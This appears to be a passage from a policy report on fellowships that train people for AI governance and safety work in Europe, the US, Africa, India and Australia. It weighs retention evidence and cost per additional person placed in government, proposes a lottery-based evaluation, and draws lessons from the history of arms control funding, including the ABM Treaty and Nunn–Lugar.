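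Applications for the spring 2026 class opened on 22 September 2025 and placements began in April, so a fellow could start work about six months after applying. That is faster than Horizon, but fellows usually work in a think tank or an international body such as the OECD. Centre for Future Generations' *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows* introduces new arrivals at one such think tank, where Talos pays for the placements and fellows join the host's research teams. A fellow who wants to enforce the AI Act still has to apply to the Commission afterwards.

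In a fundraising appeal, Talos Network reported that 58 of its 83 alumni from 2022 to 2025, or 70 per cent, had moved into roles that contribute directly to AI policy and safety. Some work at the AI Office, AISI and national parliaments, but the appeal doesn't give the number at each. If most of the 58 work at think tanks, Talos has done more to support European policy research than to ease the shortage of enforcement staff.

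Employers seem to like the fellows. Talos says it came second among sources of AI policy talent in a 2025 survey of employers by 80,000 Hours, and some hosts have taken fellows in every round. But hosts get the fellows' labour free, so their enthusiasm is less informative. A commenter on the appeal asked whether the fellows reduce the risk of catastrophe more than the people who would otherwise have got the jobs, and the appeal has no data on that.

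Talos expected to spend €2.5 million in 2026 on about 50 fellows, or €50,000 each. It puts the cost of a six-month junior placement at €20,000. A Horizon fellow's first year can cost three times Talos's total spending per fellow, mostly because Horizon pays an American professional salary for twelve months.

Most of Talos's money has come from Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker that, under its old name, also funded Horizon's first class. Talos says that some government bodies are wary of outside staff paid for by one American donor, or have rules against taking them. In the United States, staff funded by the same donor did work in the Senate. European institutions seem to have been cautious from the start, as critics wanted Congress to be, and have gone without some free help as a result.

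Talos has had trouble finding other donors. An earlier public appeal, Conrad's *Talos Network needs your support in 2025*, raised nothing. The Future of Life Institute's *Talos Network* (2026) records a recommended grant of $129,000, but that institute is also American and campaigns on AI risk. Money from a European foundation or a member state would do more to reassure a cautious ministry.

### Training officials in Africa, India and Australia

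The Pan-African AI Ethics and Governance Fellowship is a 12-week online course for mid-career and senior people from governments, regulators, companies, universities and the media, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Over 50 pan-African fellows inducted to strengthen AI ethics and governance*. The Policy Innovation Centre in Nigeria runs it with a partner organisation and support from Luminate, a foundation. Participants draft tools such as policy frameworks and audit procedures for use in African institutions. AI Safety Asia, a nonprofit, trains civil servants in Asia.

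African officials need some knowledge that a London or Washington course is unlikely to teach. Okolo and Raji explain that the African Union's 2024 strategy lists environmental harm and threats to African values among the main risks of AI. The strategy covers electronic waste, data centres' water use and the loss of indigenous knowledge. Nigeria and Kenya have both had AI bills before their legislatures, and Okolo and Raji find the main Nigerian bill short on legal and technical detail. A few people able to draft and amend such a bill could improve it considerably.

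The Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa develops expertise through research. Its Global Index on Responsible AI relied on local researchers to collect evidence about their own governments. Collecting this evidence teaches them how their state works and what a good AI policy looks like, but gives them less practice in drafting a law or running an agency.

India recruits its senior administrators as generalists, through a national examination, and moves them between departments every few years. Most of their training in AI therefore comes after they are hired, on platforms such as iGOT Karmayogi. These platforms can reach a very large number of officials, but someone who learns to read a model evaluation may be running a district's water supply two years later. India could get more from the training if it kept some trained officials in technology posts for longer.

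Australia took a shorter route by learning from another government. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, visited in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own AI security centre the following year. Jack He, an official who helped set up the Australian institute, then joined the 2026 fellowship class at IAPS in the United States. A small group of civil servants who can adapt a foreign model may not need a national talent programme at first, but they will need one if the institute grows.

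### Do local programmes feed London and Washington?

Citizenship rules close most US government jobs to foreigners, so those who go to Washington work at think tanks and companies instead. The UK's AISI can hire foreign engineers directly into government, which makes London a stronger competitor than Washington for other governments' technical staff. At least two people left the EU's AI Office for AISI in 2025. Friederike Grosse-Holz moved the other way, from AISI to the AI Office.

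Of the 27 alumni that ERA lists, at least ten are at American organisations, though some of these were probably Americans who went home. Seven are at AISI and GovAI. The 2026 class at IAPS included He as well as a serving AISI official, a researcher from a Brussels think tank and a German local politician. But IAPS lets fellows work remotely after the first two weeks, and many of them may have gone back to their old jobs with better contacts.

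The loss is more serious for poorer countries. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42 per cent of top AI researchers work abroad, and argue that higher salaries and better resources draw people away from countries that can't easily replace them. Opportunities for Africans advertises the IAPS fellowship to its readers, who would find few programmes at home that pay as well. Their home governments might gain if these fellows came back after a year or two, but no programme mentioned here publishes how many do.

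A programme's design can make participants less likely to leave. The Pan-African fellowship is online and can be done alongside a job, so participants don't have to resign or move. A full-time fellowship in a foreign capital is better training for someone without a job, but it also introduces them to foreign employers. A funder who wants to strengthen a particular government should pay for the first kind, or require the fellow's old employer to hold a post open. A funder who only wants more capable people working on AI risk may not mind where they settle.

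Even AISI loses people this way. Wallich, a former staff member, helped develop training there that has reached more than 400 British civil servants, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Wallich now manages a fellowship at Constellation, an AI safety research centre in California. Most of the civil servants who took the training are presumably still in Britain, which is a good reason to train existing staff as well as recruit exceptional candidates.

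### The American, British and European routes compared

| | US: Horizon fellow, 2027 | UK: AISI technical post | EU: Talos placement | EU: AI Office contract agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first post | About 10 months from application | Depends on the role; up to two tests and four interviews | About 6 months from application | From a few months to more than a year |
| Eligibility | Citizenship for most agency jobs; right to work for think tanks | Almost any nationality, but some posts need years of UK residence | Strong preference for EU citizens | EU citizens with two EU languages |
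| Pay | $78,000 to $190,000 or more, plus $17,000 for benefits | £65,000 to £145,000 | Paid; costs Talos about €20,000 for six months | About $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025 advertisements, lightly taxed |
| Who pays | Private donors | British government | Mostly one American donor so far | EU budget |
| Who directs the work | Host office | AISI | Host think tank | European Commission |

The pay figures aren't fully comparable, because a Talos placement is closer to an internship and the AI Office range covers several kinds of job. The table also shows why the argument about donors that has dominated discussion of Horizon hardly arises at AISI or the AI Office, where the state pays and directs the staff. The equivalent worry there is about ties to companies. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining, and the AI Office applies conflict-of-interest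 rules to its contract agents.

Public funding is also slower and less flexible. Horizon can decide to pay more next year, whereas the AI Office has to work within EU pay scales and wait for a budget. AISI got round part of this problem by adding an allowance to civil service pay and using a recruitment process that suits engineers. Other governments could copy both measures without passing an AI law.

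The AI Office selects only from people already registered in EPSO's contract staff database. Registration is open at any time, so a young European who wants to enforce the AI Act might as well register before applying to Talos.

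## Measuring what the programmes have produced

The Talos Fellowship reports that 70 per cent of its alumni moved into roles that contribute directly to AI policy and safety. TechCongress reports that over two-thirds of its fellows stay in the public sector. Horizon says, in the notice posted by Binghamton University, that over 90 per cent of its alumni are in full-time policy and government roles. A donor can't use these numbers to rank the three programmes, because each defines success differently and none reports what happened to the applicants it turned down.

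Programmes report four things. The number of people trained measures a programme's reach. The number placed shows that host offices were willing to take them, often at no cost. Retention is the share of alumni who still work in government or policy after a stated time. Many donors are ultimately paying for policy change, which is the hardest of the four to trace to one person. A programme can train and place many people without doing well on retention or policy change.

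### What the programmes report

In a January 2026 advertisement, the Horizon Institute for Public Service credited its fellowship with helping more than 100 experts fill roles. It also reported more than 80 placements, a lower figure probably because it leaves out some of the class still in training. Horizon had also supported over 1,000 people through events, advice and headhunting, and said this had led to "many dozens of job transitions". Its career accelerator had served just over 60 people in two pilot rounds and committed about $400,000 in grants, or less than $7,000 per person. Horizon planned to expand the accelerator to 100 to 150 or more people a year, with at least $1 million in grants.

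A job transition in these figures could be an internship or a senior post, and it could last three months or ten years. Horizon's 90 per cent includes think tank jobs, and Horizon doesn't say how long after the fellowship it checked. The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison with similar people who didn't take part. If 40 per cent of Horizon's rejected finalists ended up in similar jobs, the fellowship may have changed the careers of about 50 fellows in every 100, but if 80 per cent did, the same 90 per cent figure would suggest only about ten.

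TechCongress's retention rate depends heavily on which jobs are counted. *From Fellows to Staffers* (TechCongress, 2025) reports that 35 of its 130 fellows, or 27 per cent, had become full-time congressional staff by December 2025. That is consistent with two-thirds staying in the public sector, since others could have gone to federal agencies or state governments. The lower figure is the relevant one for a donor who wants Congress to have its own technologists.

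Some programmes name the places their alumni went but not how many went to each. GovAI reported that in 2025 its alumni went on to places including Google DeepMind and the US Senate. Donors who are wary of AI companies would want to know those numbers.

### Fellows compared with finalists

*Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Sciepura, Wall and Linos, 2025) provides the strongest evidence on how a fellowship affects a career. It follows 2,141 people from 17 cohorts of applicants to four American fellowships, and compares those who became fellows with finalists who got no offer or no placement. Both groups wanted a government job enough to get through a competitive selection process, so this comparison is much fairer than one between fellows and the general public.

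A brief with the same title, by Linos, Sciepura and Wall (2025), identifies the four programmes as the Presidential Management Fellows; Foster America, which works on child welfare; Govern For America, which sends recent graduates into state and local government; and Public Rights Project, which places lawyers. The researchers took job histories from Revelio Labs, a company that compiles public professional profiles. The histories covered the ten years before each person applied and up to nine years afterwards.

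They analysed the histories with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share working in government rose from 20 per cent before applying to 75 per cent afterwards among fellows, and from 25 to 50 per cent among finalists. The estimated effect is the difference between the fellows' increase of 55 percentage points and the finalists' increase of 25, which is 30 points. Measuring each group against its own starting point removes any fixed difference between them, such as one group having more government experience to begin with.

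The researchers also found a 30-point gap for the year after the fellowship. It then narrowed but was still statistically significant eight years after the fellowship began, or six to seven years after its one- or two-year term ended. Finalists were 12 points more likely than fellows to work in education or academia, 7 points more likely to work in professional services such as consulting or law, and 6 points more likely to work elsewhere in the private sector. They had not dropped out of work, and they were no more likely than fellows to be in graduate school.

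Linos and colleagues found that 57 per cent of finalists worked in government anyway at some point in the years after the fellowship period. This suggests that fellowships work partly by getting people into government sooner. The 57 per cent can't be added to the 30 points to get the share of fellows who stayed, because it counts everyone who held a government job at any time in those years, while the 30 points describes a single year.

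The narrowing gap could mean that finalists were catching up or that fellows were leaving. Linos told Harvard Kennedy School that the programmes help people stay, and a gap that lasts eight years fits that reading. But *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows’ career trajectories?*, from the People Lab, which she directs, leaves the reasons for the effect to future work. The distinction matters for AI policy because a fellowship that mostly gets people into policy work sooner is worth a lot to a donor who expects the main decisions in 2027 or 2028, and much less to one with a twenty-year horizon.

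The method can't remove differences between the groups that only show up later. Someone who plans thirty years of public service and someone who wants two years of it may have identical CVs when they apply. If selectors can tell them apart in an interview, part of the 30 points comes from good selection. Some of the finalists who got no placement may also have stopped looking when a company made a better offer. Both problems would make the fellowship look more effective than it was, so the true effect is probably somewhat below 30 points.

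The measure of success may count a finalist who went to work for a state university as having left government, even though the state pays the salary, because the researchers give state universities as an example of academic employers. It may also miss people in sensitive security posts if they have no public profile.

None of the four was an AI programme, mainly because AI programmes are too young, while fields such as arms control have had decades to produce results. A study that follows people for eight years needs cohorts that began at least eight years ago, but Horizon's first 15 fellows started in 2022. TechCongress is old enough, but it began with two fellows.

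The 30-point effect may not carry over to AI policy. Agencies could keep Presidential Management Fellows on in permanent jobs, but OPM tells them not to do this with people on IPA assignments. AI specialists also have unusually well-paid alternatives, and both of these differences would reduce the effect. But because there are so few ways into AI policy, rejected finalists may find it harder to get there on their own, which would increase the effect. The two fields also differ in what counts as success. About two-thirds of Horizon's first class went to think tanks, which Horizon counts as policy work but Sciepura and colleagues would count as leaving government.

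### Why another study found only 17 per cent

Sarah Schacht studied three programmes that, like many AI fellowships, bring technologists into government. She found that 76 of 438 fellows, or 17 per cent, were still working in government two jobs after the fellowship. FedManager's *New Report Explores Early Innovation Fellowship Programs and Government Employment Outcomes* gives rates of 20 per cent for the Presidential Innovation Fellows, 17 per cent for Fuse Corps and 16 per cent for Code for America. Her data began between 2011 and 2015, depending on the programme, and ended in 2019.

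The two studies measured different things, so this result need not contradict the Harvard one. Schacht reported the share of fellows who remained, while Sciepura and colleagues reported how much higher that share was among fellows than among finalists. A programme that retains 17 per cent of its fellows may have raised the figure from 2 per cent, and one that retains 90 per cent may have changed nothing if its recruits were all going into government anyway.

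Schacht's figure does put an upper limit on the effect, though. If 17 of every 100 fellows are in government at a given point, the programme can't be responsible for more than those 17. So for these three programmes, the effect two jobs later was well below the 30 points that Sciepura and colleagues found in the first year.

Part of the difference is timing, since two jobs later may be several years later. Another part is the type of programme. The technology fellowships advertised themselves as a "tour of duty", and Schacht suggests some people used them as a career break or a way to change direction. About 20 per cent of the fellows became vendors to government within two years.

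Her data were also patchy, because she relied on LinkedIn, public CVs and fellows' own reports, and a surprising number of fellows left no public trace within a year. If, to take an invented figure, 60 of the 438 were untraceable and all of them worked in government, the true share in government would be 31 per cent. Counting by jobs is also awkward, because a fellow who took one government post and stayed for ten years has no second job to count.

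The programmes' own numbers can be much higher than Schacht's 20 per cent. The Presidential Innovation Fellows' *2020 Impact Report* says that more than half of its fellows take technical leadership roles in government after the programme. Both figures could be accurate if many fellows take one government job and then leave. A donor should ask for the figure one year after the programme and again after five.

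One of Schacht's explanations is that fellows who want to stay often start looking for jobs too late, when they should begin six to eight months before the fellowship ends. A programme could easily put that date in the calendar on the first day, which might raise its retention. Schacht also recommends a waiting period before former fellows can sell to government. The nearest equivalent in AI policy would be a waiting period before a fellow joins a company that the host office oversees.

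### The same person, counted twice

Adding up the totals of several programmes exaggerates what they achieved together, because people often pass through more than one. In a hand-built dataset of 647 alumni and current participants in nine AI safety and governance fellowships, 139 people, or 21.5 per cent, had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one beforehand and 72 had done one afterwards, so 13 had done both.

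| Fellowship | People in the dataset | Did any other fellowship | Did one before | Did one after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | 118 | 20.3% | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| Talos | 62 | 32.3% | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| ERA | 84 | 29.8% | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| All nine | 647 | 21.5% | 12.4% | 11.1% |

ERA's alumni were twice as likely to do another fellowship afterwards as to have done one before, which suggests that ERA often works as a first step. The dataset records 13 links between ERA and GovAI, nine between GovAI and IAPS, and seven between GovAI and Talos. The dataset includes people who were still in a fellowship, so the share who go on to another will be higher than it shows.

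Claire Dennis, for example, went from ERA to GovAI and later to Microsoft, so both ERA and GovAI could fairly list her as a success. If they did, a donor who funds both would see one career counted twice.

Repeat fellowships are not clearly a waste. Some people need six months of paid research and a second supervisor to move into a new field, and two fellowships are one way to provide that. Almost seven in eight people had done no earlier fellowship, so the overlap is also smaller than critics of a closed network might expect. But a donor working out the cost of a successful move should include every fellowship the person needed.

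By a rough estimate from the same data, 4.5 per cent, about 30 people, worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. The estimate rests on quick and partly subjective judgements, and the largest programme in the dataset, MATS, mainly trains technical researchers. Still, a donor who thinks those companies are the source of the danger might consider these 30 people's work harmful, and no programme subtracts them from its headline figure.

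### What one additional person costs

Paying a hundred fellows the $113,000 a year listed for the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* would cost $11.3 million. If the fellowship had the effect Sciepura and colleagues found, 30 more of the hundred would be in government a year after it ended than if they had not done the fellowship. That comes to about $377,000 for each additional person, not counting benefits, training and staff.

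The result is very sensitive to its assumptions. The table takes pay and stipends from Horizon's 2026 and 2027 terms and varies the effect.

| Assumptions | Cost per fellow | Effect | Cost per additional person in government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 base pay, one year | $113,000 | 30 points | $377,000 |
| 2027 pay and all stipends, one year | $153,000 | 30 points | $510,000 |
| The same, for a senior fellow | $213,000 | 30 points | $710,000 |
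| 2027 pay and stipends, two years | About $300,000 | 30 points | $1 million |
| 2027 pay and stipends, one year | $153,000 | 17 points, the ceiling from Schacht's data | $900,000 |
| 2027 pay and stipends, one year | $153,000 | 10 points | $1.5 million |

Overheads would raise all of these figures. Open Philanthropy's grant for the first class came to about $191,000 for each of the 15 fellows and presumably paid for more than salaries. If the programme's effect was 30 percentage points, that is roughly $638,000 per additional person.

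The calculation understates the benefits because it omits the value of the fellowship year. A Senate office gets a year of skilled work, and if that work is worth what the fellow is paid, any later career in government is a benefit at no extra cost. A programme that places people in busy offices can therefore justify its cost even if only a modest share of fellows stay in government. This argument is weaker for a think tank placement in which the fellow mostly learns.

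How long the additional people stay also matters. Suppose the gap falls steadily from 30 points in the first year after the fellowship to 10 in the seventh. Over those seven years, a hundred fellows would together spend 140 more years in government than they would have without the fellowship. At the 2027 cost of $153,000 per fellow, each additional year would cost about $109,000, less than Horizon pays a fellow. The figures for the gap are invented, but Sciepura and colleagues did find a gap that shrinks but persists.

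None of these figures accounts for displacement. Government has a limited number of posts, so when a fellow wins one, somebody else usually doesn't. Sciepura and colleagues measured what happened to individuals, and 30 additional fellows in government may leave the total number of staff unchanged. If so, the public gains only to the extent that the fellows do their jobs better than the people who would otherwise have been hired. That gain could be large for an AI post, where the alternative may be an aide who covers AI along with several other subjects, but close to nothing for a general policy job with fifty good applicants.

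### Claiming credit for a law

TechCongress lists contributions its fellows have made, and the claims vary in strength. Fellows helped organise the Senate hearing at which OpenAI's chief executive testified, and helped draft the House report on technology monopolies. A colleague could confirm either contribution in a phone call. TechCongress also makes a much larger claim, crediting its fellows with "driving enactment" of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which bans imports from the Chinese region of Xinjiang. Congress passed the act almost without opposition, so it would very likely have become law without any particular aide, though a fellow could still have affected when it passed or what it said.

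New America published a similar account from TechCongress's founder, who credited 22 technologists sent to Congress during the pandemic with work that included writing the technology provisions of the COVID relief packages and getting a bill on emergency medical stockpiles signed into law. The claim about the relief packages is easier to check because drafts of the provisions are dated.

To show that a fellow influenced a law, an evaluator needs evidence, beyond a supervisor's praise, that the fellow's work reached the text and that the member's office would otherwise have acted differently. The best proof of the first would be a dated memo or draft containing wording that appears in the final law and in no earlier bill, lobbyist's paper or think tank proposal. For the second, the evaluator would look at what the member had said and voted for before the fellow arrived, and ask colleagues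 who disagreed with the fellow what changed the member's mind.

By this standard, Allison Jia's account of her work on the PREPARED for AI Act is promising, because the committee's drafts could confirm it. The dispute over the GAIN AI Act remains unresolved because neither kind of evidence is public.

Some of the most useful influence leaves almost no trace, as when a fellow persuades a senator to drop a badly drafted amendment before anyone outside the office has seen it. Counting laws would miss this, and would reward fellows for adding text regardless of its quality. An evaluator should therefore ask for examples of advice that stopped a proposal as well as advice that started one, and have a specialist with no tie to the programme judge whether the advice was sound.

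Programmes that describe themselves as neutral, such as Horizon and TechCongress, have a reason not to examine their fellows' influence on policy too closely. Evidence that a fellow changed a bill in the direction a donor wanted would impress the donor, but it is also what critics of these fellowships have been trying to find. A programme can reduce this problem by publishing every case it examines, including those in which fellows pushed in opposite directions or against a donor's known views.

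### An evaluation that a programme could run

Horizon already has most of what it would need, including a class of about 35, more good applicants than places, and a fixed timetable. Before making any offers, it could start by asking all finalists for permission to contact them for five years. It would record each person's current job, government experience, earlier fellowships and plans, along with the selectors' scores.

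Selectors would then choose the 25 finalists they are surest of. For the last ten places, they would name 20 people they can't confidently rank and draw ten by lot. The programme would lose very little, because the selectors had no firm preference among the 20, and their interviews and tests predict performance only moderately well. The lottery makes those drawn and those not drawn alike on average, even in ambition and other qualities that don't appear on a CV, which addresses the main weakness of the finalist comparison.

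A single year's lottery, with ten people in each group, is far too small to measure the effect reliably. If 75 per cent of fellows and 45 per cent of the others later worked in government or policy, an evaluator would need roughly 40 people in each group to detect the gap reliably, or four annual classes. Detecting an effect half that size would require about 170 people in each group, or 17 years of classes. If four programmes of Horizon's size ran the same lottery and pooled their results, that would fall to a little over four years. A large donor that funds several of them could make participation a condition of its grants.

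People who lose the draw may reapply and get in the next year. The evaluator should still keep them in the comparison group, because removing them would take out its most determined members and make the fellowship look better. Winners who turn down the place should likewise stay in the fellows' group.

One, three and five years after the fellowship would have ended, the evaluator would put each person in a single category: government, think tank, advocacy group, AI company safety team, other AI company job, university, something else, or unknown. Donors could add up whichever categories they care about. The evaluator should report each share as a range to account for the unknowns. If 60 of 100 fellows are in government, 25 are elsewhere and 15 can't be found, the share in government is between 60 and 75 per cent.

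To study policy work, the evaluator could randomly select ten fellows from each class and one substantial assignment from each fellow. The evaluator would read the drafts that the host office is willing to share and interview the supervisor and someone who disagreed with the fellow's advice. Random cases would show what a typical fellow does, which success stories chosen by the programme can't. Some hosts would refuse, especially where the work is classified, and the evaluator should report how many did.

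Someone outside the programme should run all this. UK Research and Innovation, a public funding body, had two University of Sheffield researchers evaluate a British policy fellowship scheme, and *Stepping Out* (Flinders and Benson-Egglenton, 2024) presents their early-stage evaluation. Horizon could hire a university team and promise in advance to publish whatever the team finds. If the work cost as much as one fellow's first year, it would add less than 1 per cent to the cost of pay and stipends for four classes of 35.

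The programme and its donors should also agree beforehand what result would change their plans. They might decide, for example, to move money from the fellowship to the accelerator if the effect is below 10 points, unless host offices can show that the fellowship year was worth its cost. With only 40 people in each group, though, a measured effect of 10 points could easily come from a true effect of zero or 30, so they would need results from several programmes before acting on it.

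## What arms control and biosecurity training programmes show over decades

AI fellowships are too new to show what their alumni achieve over a whole career, but American foundations have paid to develop arms control experts since about 1960. Some of those experts have entered government, helped negotiate treaties and retired, and the field has since lost several of its main funders.

### How the United States built its experts

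RAND began in 1946 as a project of the US Army Air Forces. Its early strategists, including the economist Thomas Schelling, moved between RAND and universities. By the end of the 1950s, Washington and Moscow were both proposing complete disarmament on terms each knew the other would refuse. In the summer of 1960, a group met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to look for smaller agreements that two hostile powers might keep. Arms Control Wonk (2012), a specialist blog, lists Schelling, his co-author Morton Halperin and the physicist Hans Bethe among those present.

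In the autumn of 1960, Schelling and Halperin tried out chapters of their book *Strategy and Arms Control* on a joint Harvard–MIT seminar. Ford Foundation money helped pay for the work, according to Epicenter's *The Power of Restraint in the “Golden Age” of Arms Control*. The seminar's members included McGeorge Bundy, Walt Rostow, Henry Rowen, Carl Kaysen and Abram Chayes. John F. Kennedy won the presidency that November, and within about a year all five had posts in his administration, with Bundy as national security adviser.

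The seminar worked faster than any fellowship for beginners could have, because these men were already senior. It gave them a common way of thinking about a problem they would soon be responsible for. It was closer to the dinners and expert sessions that Horizon and FAI now hold for senior policymakers than to Horizon's fellowship. The circle was also narrow. Arms Control Wonk (2019) points out that the listed participants in one of the 1960 projects were all white men except for two women.

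In 1961 Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which gave arms control experts an employer inside government. Franklin Long, a Cornell chemist, was one of its assistant directors. In the late 1960s President Nixon was about to put him in charge of the National Science Foundation but dropped the nomination on learning that he opposed missile defences.

By the early 1970s Bundy was president of the Ford Foundation. He and Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist, worried that the experts of the Second World War generation would retire without successors. In 1973 Ford set aside $4.5 million for university centres. Harvard received $3 million, Cornell received $400,000, and MIT and an institute in Geneva also received grants. Four years later Ford promised Harvard another $4 million, partly as a permanent endowment, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A $4 Million Vote of Confidence*.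 Harvard's centre had 11 fellows in its first year and more than 400 over the next quarter of a century.

The MacArthur Foundation began funding work on peace and security in 1984 and gave $133 million to 655 recipients in seven years. It also paid for fellowships that the Social Science Research Council ran for doctoral students and recent PhDs who wanted to work in the field.

The Scoville Peace Fellowship, which began in 1987, is the closest of these schemes to today's junior AI fellowships. It places recent graduates in Washington think tanks and advocacy groups for up to nine months and prefers people without much Washington experience. Fellows are paid at a rate of $48,948 a year, well below the $78,000 that Horizon offers junior fellows. The fellowship's *Impact* reports 222 fellowships so far, 134 of them awarded to women, and 129 fellows who went on to a graduate degree. That is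 about six fellows a year, compared with 35 in Horizon's latest class.

*Scoville Fellows* (2015), published by Carnegie Corporation of New York, which helped fund the fellowship, contains updates from ten former fellows. Four were then working on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Three of the others were students, and one ran a think tank on economic and social policy. Carnegie presumably chose fellows with good news to report, so the share of all fellows who stayed in the field may be lower.

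Fellows who stay in arms control can influence policy from outside government, but a count of government placements would leave them out. Daryl Kimball, for example, was a Scoville fellow at Physicians for Social Responsibility in 1989, then joined its staff and led its campaign for a law to halt American nuclear tests. Congress passed one, which helped to start negotiations on a test ban treaty. Kimball later became head of the Arms Control Association, where he mentored another Scoville fellow, Kelsey Davenport, who stayed on to direct its nonproliferation work.

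### Did experts make the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty?

Adler (1992) makes the boldest claim for this community in *The emergence of cooperation*. He credits the 1972 treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to build almost no defences against each other's long-range missiles, to an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share beliefs about how something works and what governments should do about it.

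The experts' central idea was that missile defences could make war more likely. If one country can shoot down many incoming missiles, its rival will build more missiles to get through. In a crisis, the defended country may also be tempted to strike first, because it would then have to stop only the few missiles its rival had left. Both countries are therefore safer if neither has missile defences. Nobody had fought a nuclear war that could confirm this theory. Adler argues that American experts developed it, persuaded their own government of it, spread it to the Soviet Union, and saw it written into the treaty.

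*The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) gives a less flattering account, in which many of the Americans who shaped the treaty wanted an advantage over the Soviets. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, thought American electronics would eventually produce far better defences than Soviet industry could. In March 1969 Laird proposed a defence system with a dozen sites. Gerard Smith, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and Secretary of State William Rogers wanted to stop building such defences altogether.

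Congress broke the deadlock. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on money for the first phase, and the vice-president cast the deciding vote. Laird and Packard concluded that they would get only two sites for the time being. They then supported a strict limit, because it would hold the Soviets to whatever Congress would allow the Pentagon. In April 1970 American negotiators proposed one or two sites each, and the Soviets accepted the principle at once.

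When senators seemed willing to pay for more sites, the Pentagon abandoned the low limit and demanded four American sites for every Soviet one. Nixon eventually settled for two each. Laird and Packard would have kept to the low limit if the experts' theory had persuaded them, so on this evidence Maurer explains the Pentagon's behaviour much better than Adler does. A later book by Maurer, based on newly opened archives, extends the argument to the arms talks as a whole.

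Adler's account still explains something Maurer takes for granted, which is why the government already had a proposal for a ban when Congress changed what was possible. Smith and Rogers had worked out the case for one before Laird had any use for it, and their case came from the kind of thinking done in Cambridge. Soviet motives are harder to judge. Moscow may have accepted quickly because the theory had persuaded it or because it feared American technology. Both explanations fit equally well, and Maurer describes the evidence on Soviet motives as limited and mixed.

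The experts also made concessions to win their allies' support. Laird's side kept the right to test defences and insisted on a clause allowing either country to withdraw, which Smith's side thought unnecessary. The United States used that clause to leave the treaty in 2002.

Adler says in passing that the arms control community was several factions that agreed on enough to oppose common rivals. This may be the article's most useful point for someone building an AI programme because, if it is right, a field can be influential without recruiting people who all think alike.

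### Nunn–Lugar, from grant to law

The link between foundation money and policy is easier to trace in the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons after the Cold War. *Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis, 2013), published by Open Philanthropy, reviews histories and memoirs to try to work out what the foundations contributed.

Carnegie started a programme on avoiding nuclear war in 1983, soon after David Hamburg became its president. The programme paid for research and for regular meetings between American and Soviet experts. Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, attended many of its events. In 1989 MacArthur gave the Brookings Institution $5 million over five years, which helped Brookings, Harvard and Stanford study how the two countries could work together to reduce nuclear dangers.

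After a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev failed in August 1991, Senator Sam Nunn returned from Moscow convinced that the Soviet Union might lose control of its weapons. He and Representative Les Aspin proposed a package combining help with the weapons and humanitarian aid. Foreign aid was unpopular with voters and the White House gave little support, so the two withdrew the plan on 13 November.

A Harvard team under the physicist Ashton Carter had just spent six months studying the Soviet arsenal with Carnegie funding. The Los Angeles Times' *Funds Sought to Control Soviet 'Loose Nukes'* reported Carter's estimate that the Soviets would need seven years to dismantle the weapons without American technical help. On 19 November Hamburg brought Carter, William Perry of Stanford and John Steinbruner of Brookings to meet Nunn and Lugar. Carter stayed behind to draft a bill with three of the senators'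 aides. Two days later he briefed 16 senators over breakfast, and on 25 November the Senate passed the measure 86 to 8.

In a speech archived on the Clinton White House website, Nunn later said that Carter's report had "an astounding effect". He also said the first plan was withdrawn in late September, but the newspaper reported in November that this had happened the week before. Much of the Nunn–Lugar story rests on the memories of people who were proud of it, so small errors like this are a reason for some caution.

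Soskis notes that several historians treat the failed plan as a kind of scientific control, because the same Senate rejected one bill, heard the briefing, and passed another. But other things also changed in those twelve days. Nunn had gained a Republican partner. The senators had cut the proposal back mostly to weapons so they could present it as defence rather than aid. Soviet officials had also come to Washington to ask for help, and one historian of the episode thinks they did more than anyone to convey the urgency.

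Commonwealth Club's *Nunn-Lugar* says the Harvard and Stanford scholars conceived the approach. That seems too generous, because the senators' aides were already working on a similar scheme when Carter arrived. Soskis thinks Nunn might have passed something like it without the study, but almost certainly not as quickly. The Soviet Union dissolved a month after the vote, so the time saved may have mattered a great deal.

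Carter helped write the law's text, which meets half of the standard suggested earlier for crediting a fellow with a law. No one has shown that an AI fellow did the same for a major bill. It is still uncertain whether Congress would have acted anyway.

The same people then ran the programme. Carter became the assistant secretary of defense responsible for it, Perry became defense secretary, and Laura Holgate, a junior member of the Harvard team, joined the Pentagon in 1993 to work on it. By 2009 the programme had eliminated 7,514 nuclear warheads, 768 intercontinental missiles and 32 submarines. Officials who understood the subject spent decades carrying out a law that had passed in less than two weeks.

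### When the funders left

Foundations lost interest once the Cold War ended. Ford turned to domestic problems, and MacArthur widened its security programme to cover subjects such as migration and the environment. The State Department absorbed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1999.

Ford had tried to protect its investment. In 1978 it gave Cornell $500,000 towards a permanent endowment, on condition that the university added $250,000 and went on supporting the programme each year. Cornell's president also promised to look for more endowment money. Five years later a Cornell vice-president admitted in a memo that this had not happened. Ford had turned to other priorities and never enforced the terms.

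Funding dropped again around 2002. Arms control groups first competed harder for the remaining money, then began to discuss how the field should be organised, according to the Kirsch Foundation's *The Nuclear Weapons Crisis*.

Between 2015 and 2020, MacArthur spent $100 million on a "big bet" against nuclear danger, on top of some $460 million over the previous three decades. It left the field after its own evaluation found that international controls on nuclear weapons had weakened considerably over the period and that there was no clear path from the grants to the results it wanted.

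A foundation with $20 million a year cannot stop Russia and the United States from abandoning treaties, so the loss of those treaties does not show that the money was wasted. MacArthur had set a goal that no amount of good staffing could guarantee, and then judged the work by it. A donor who expects an AI fellowship to prevent a catastrophe could make the same mistake. It is fairer to judge a talent programme by whether trained people were in the right offices and whether their advice was sound.

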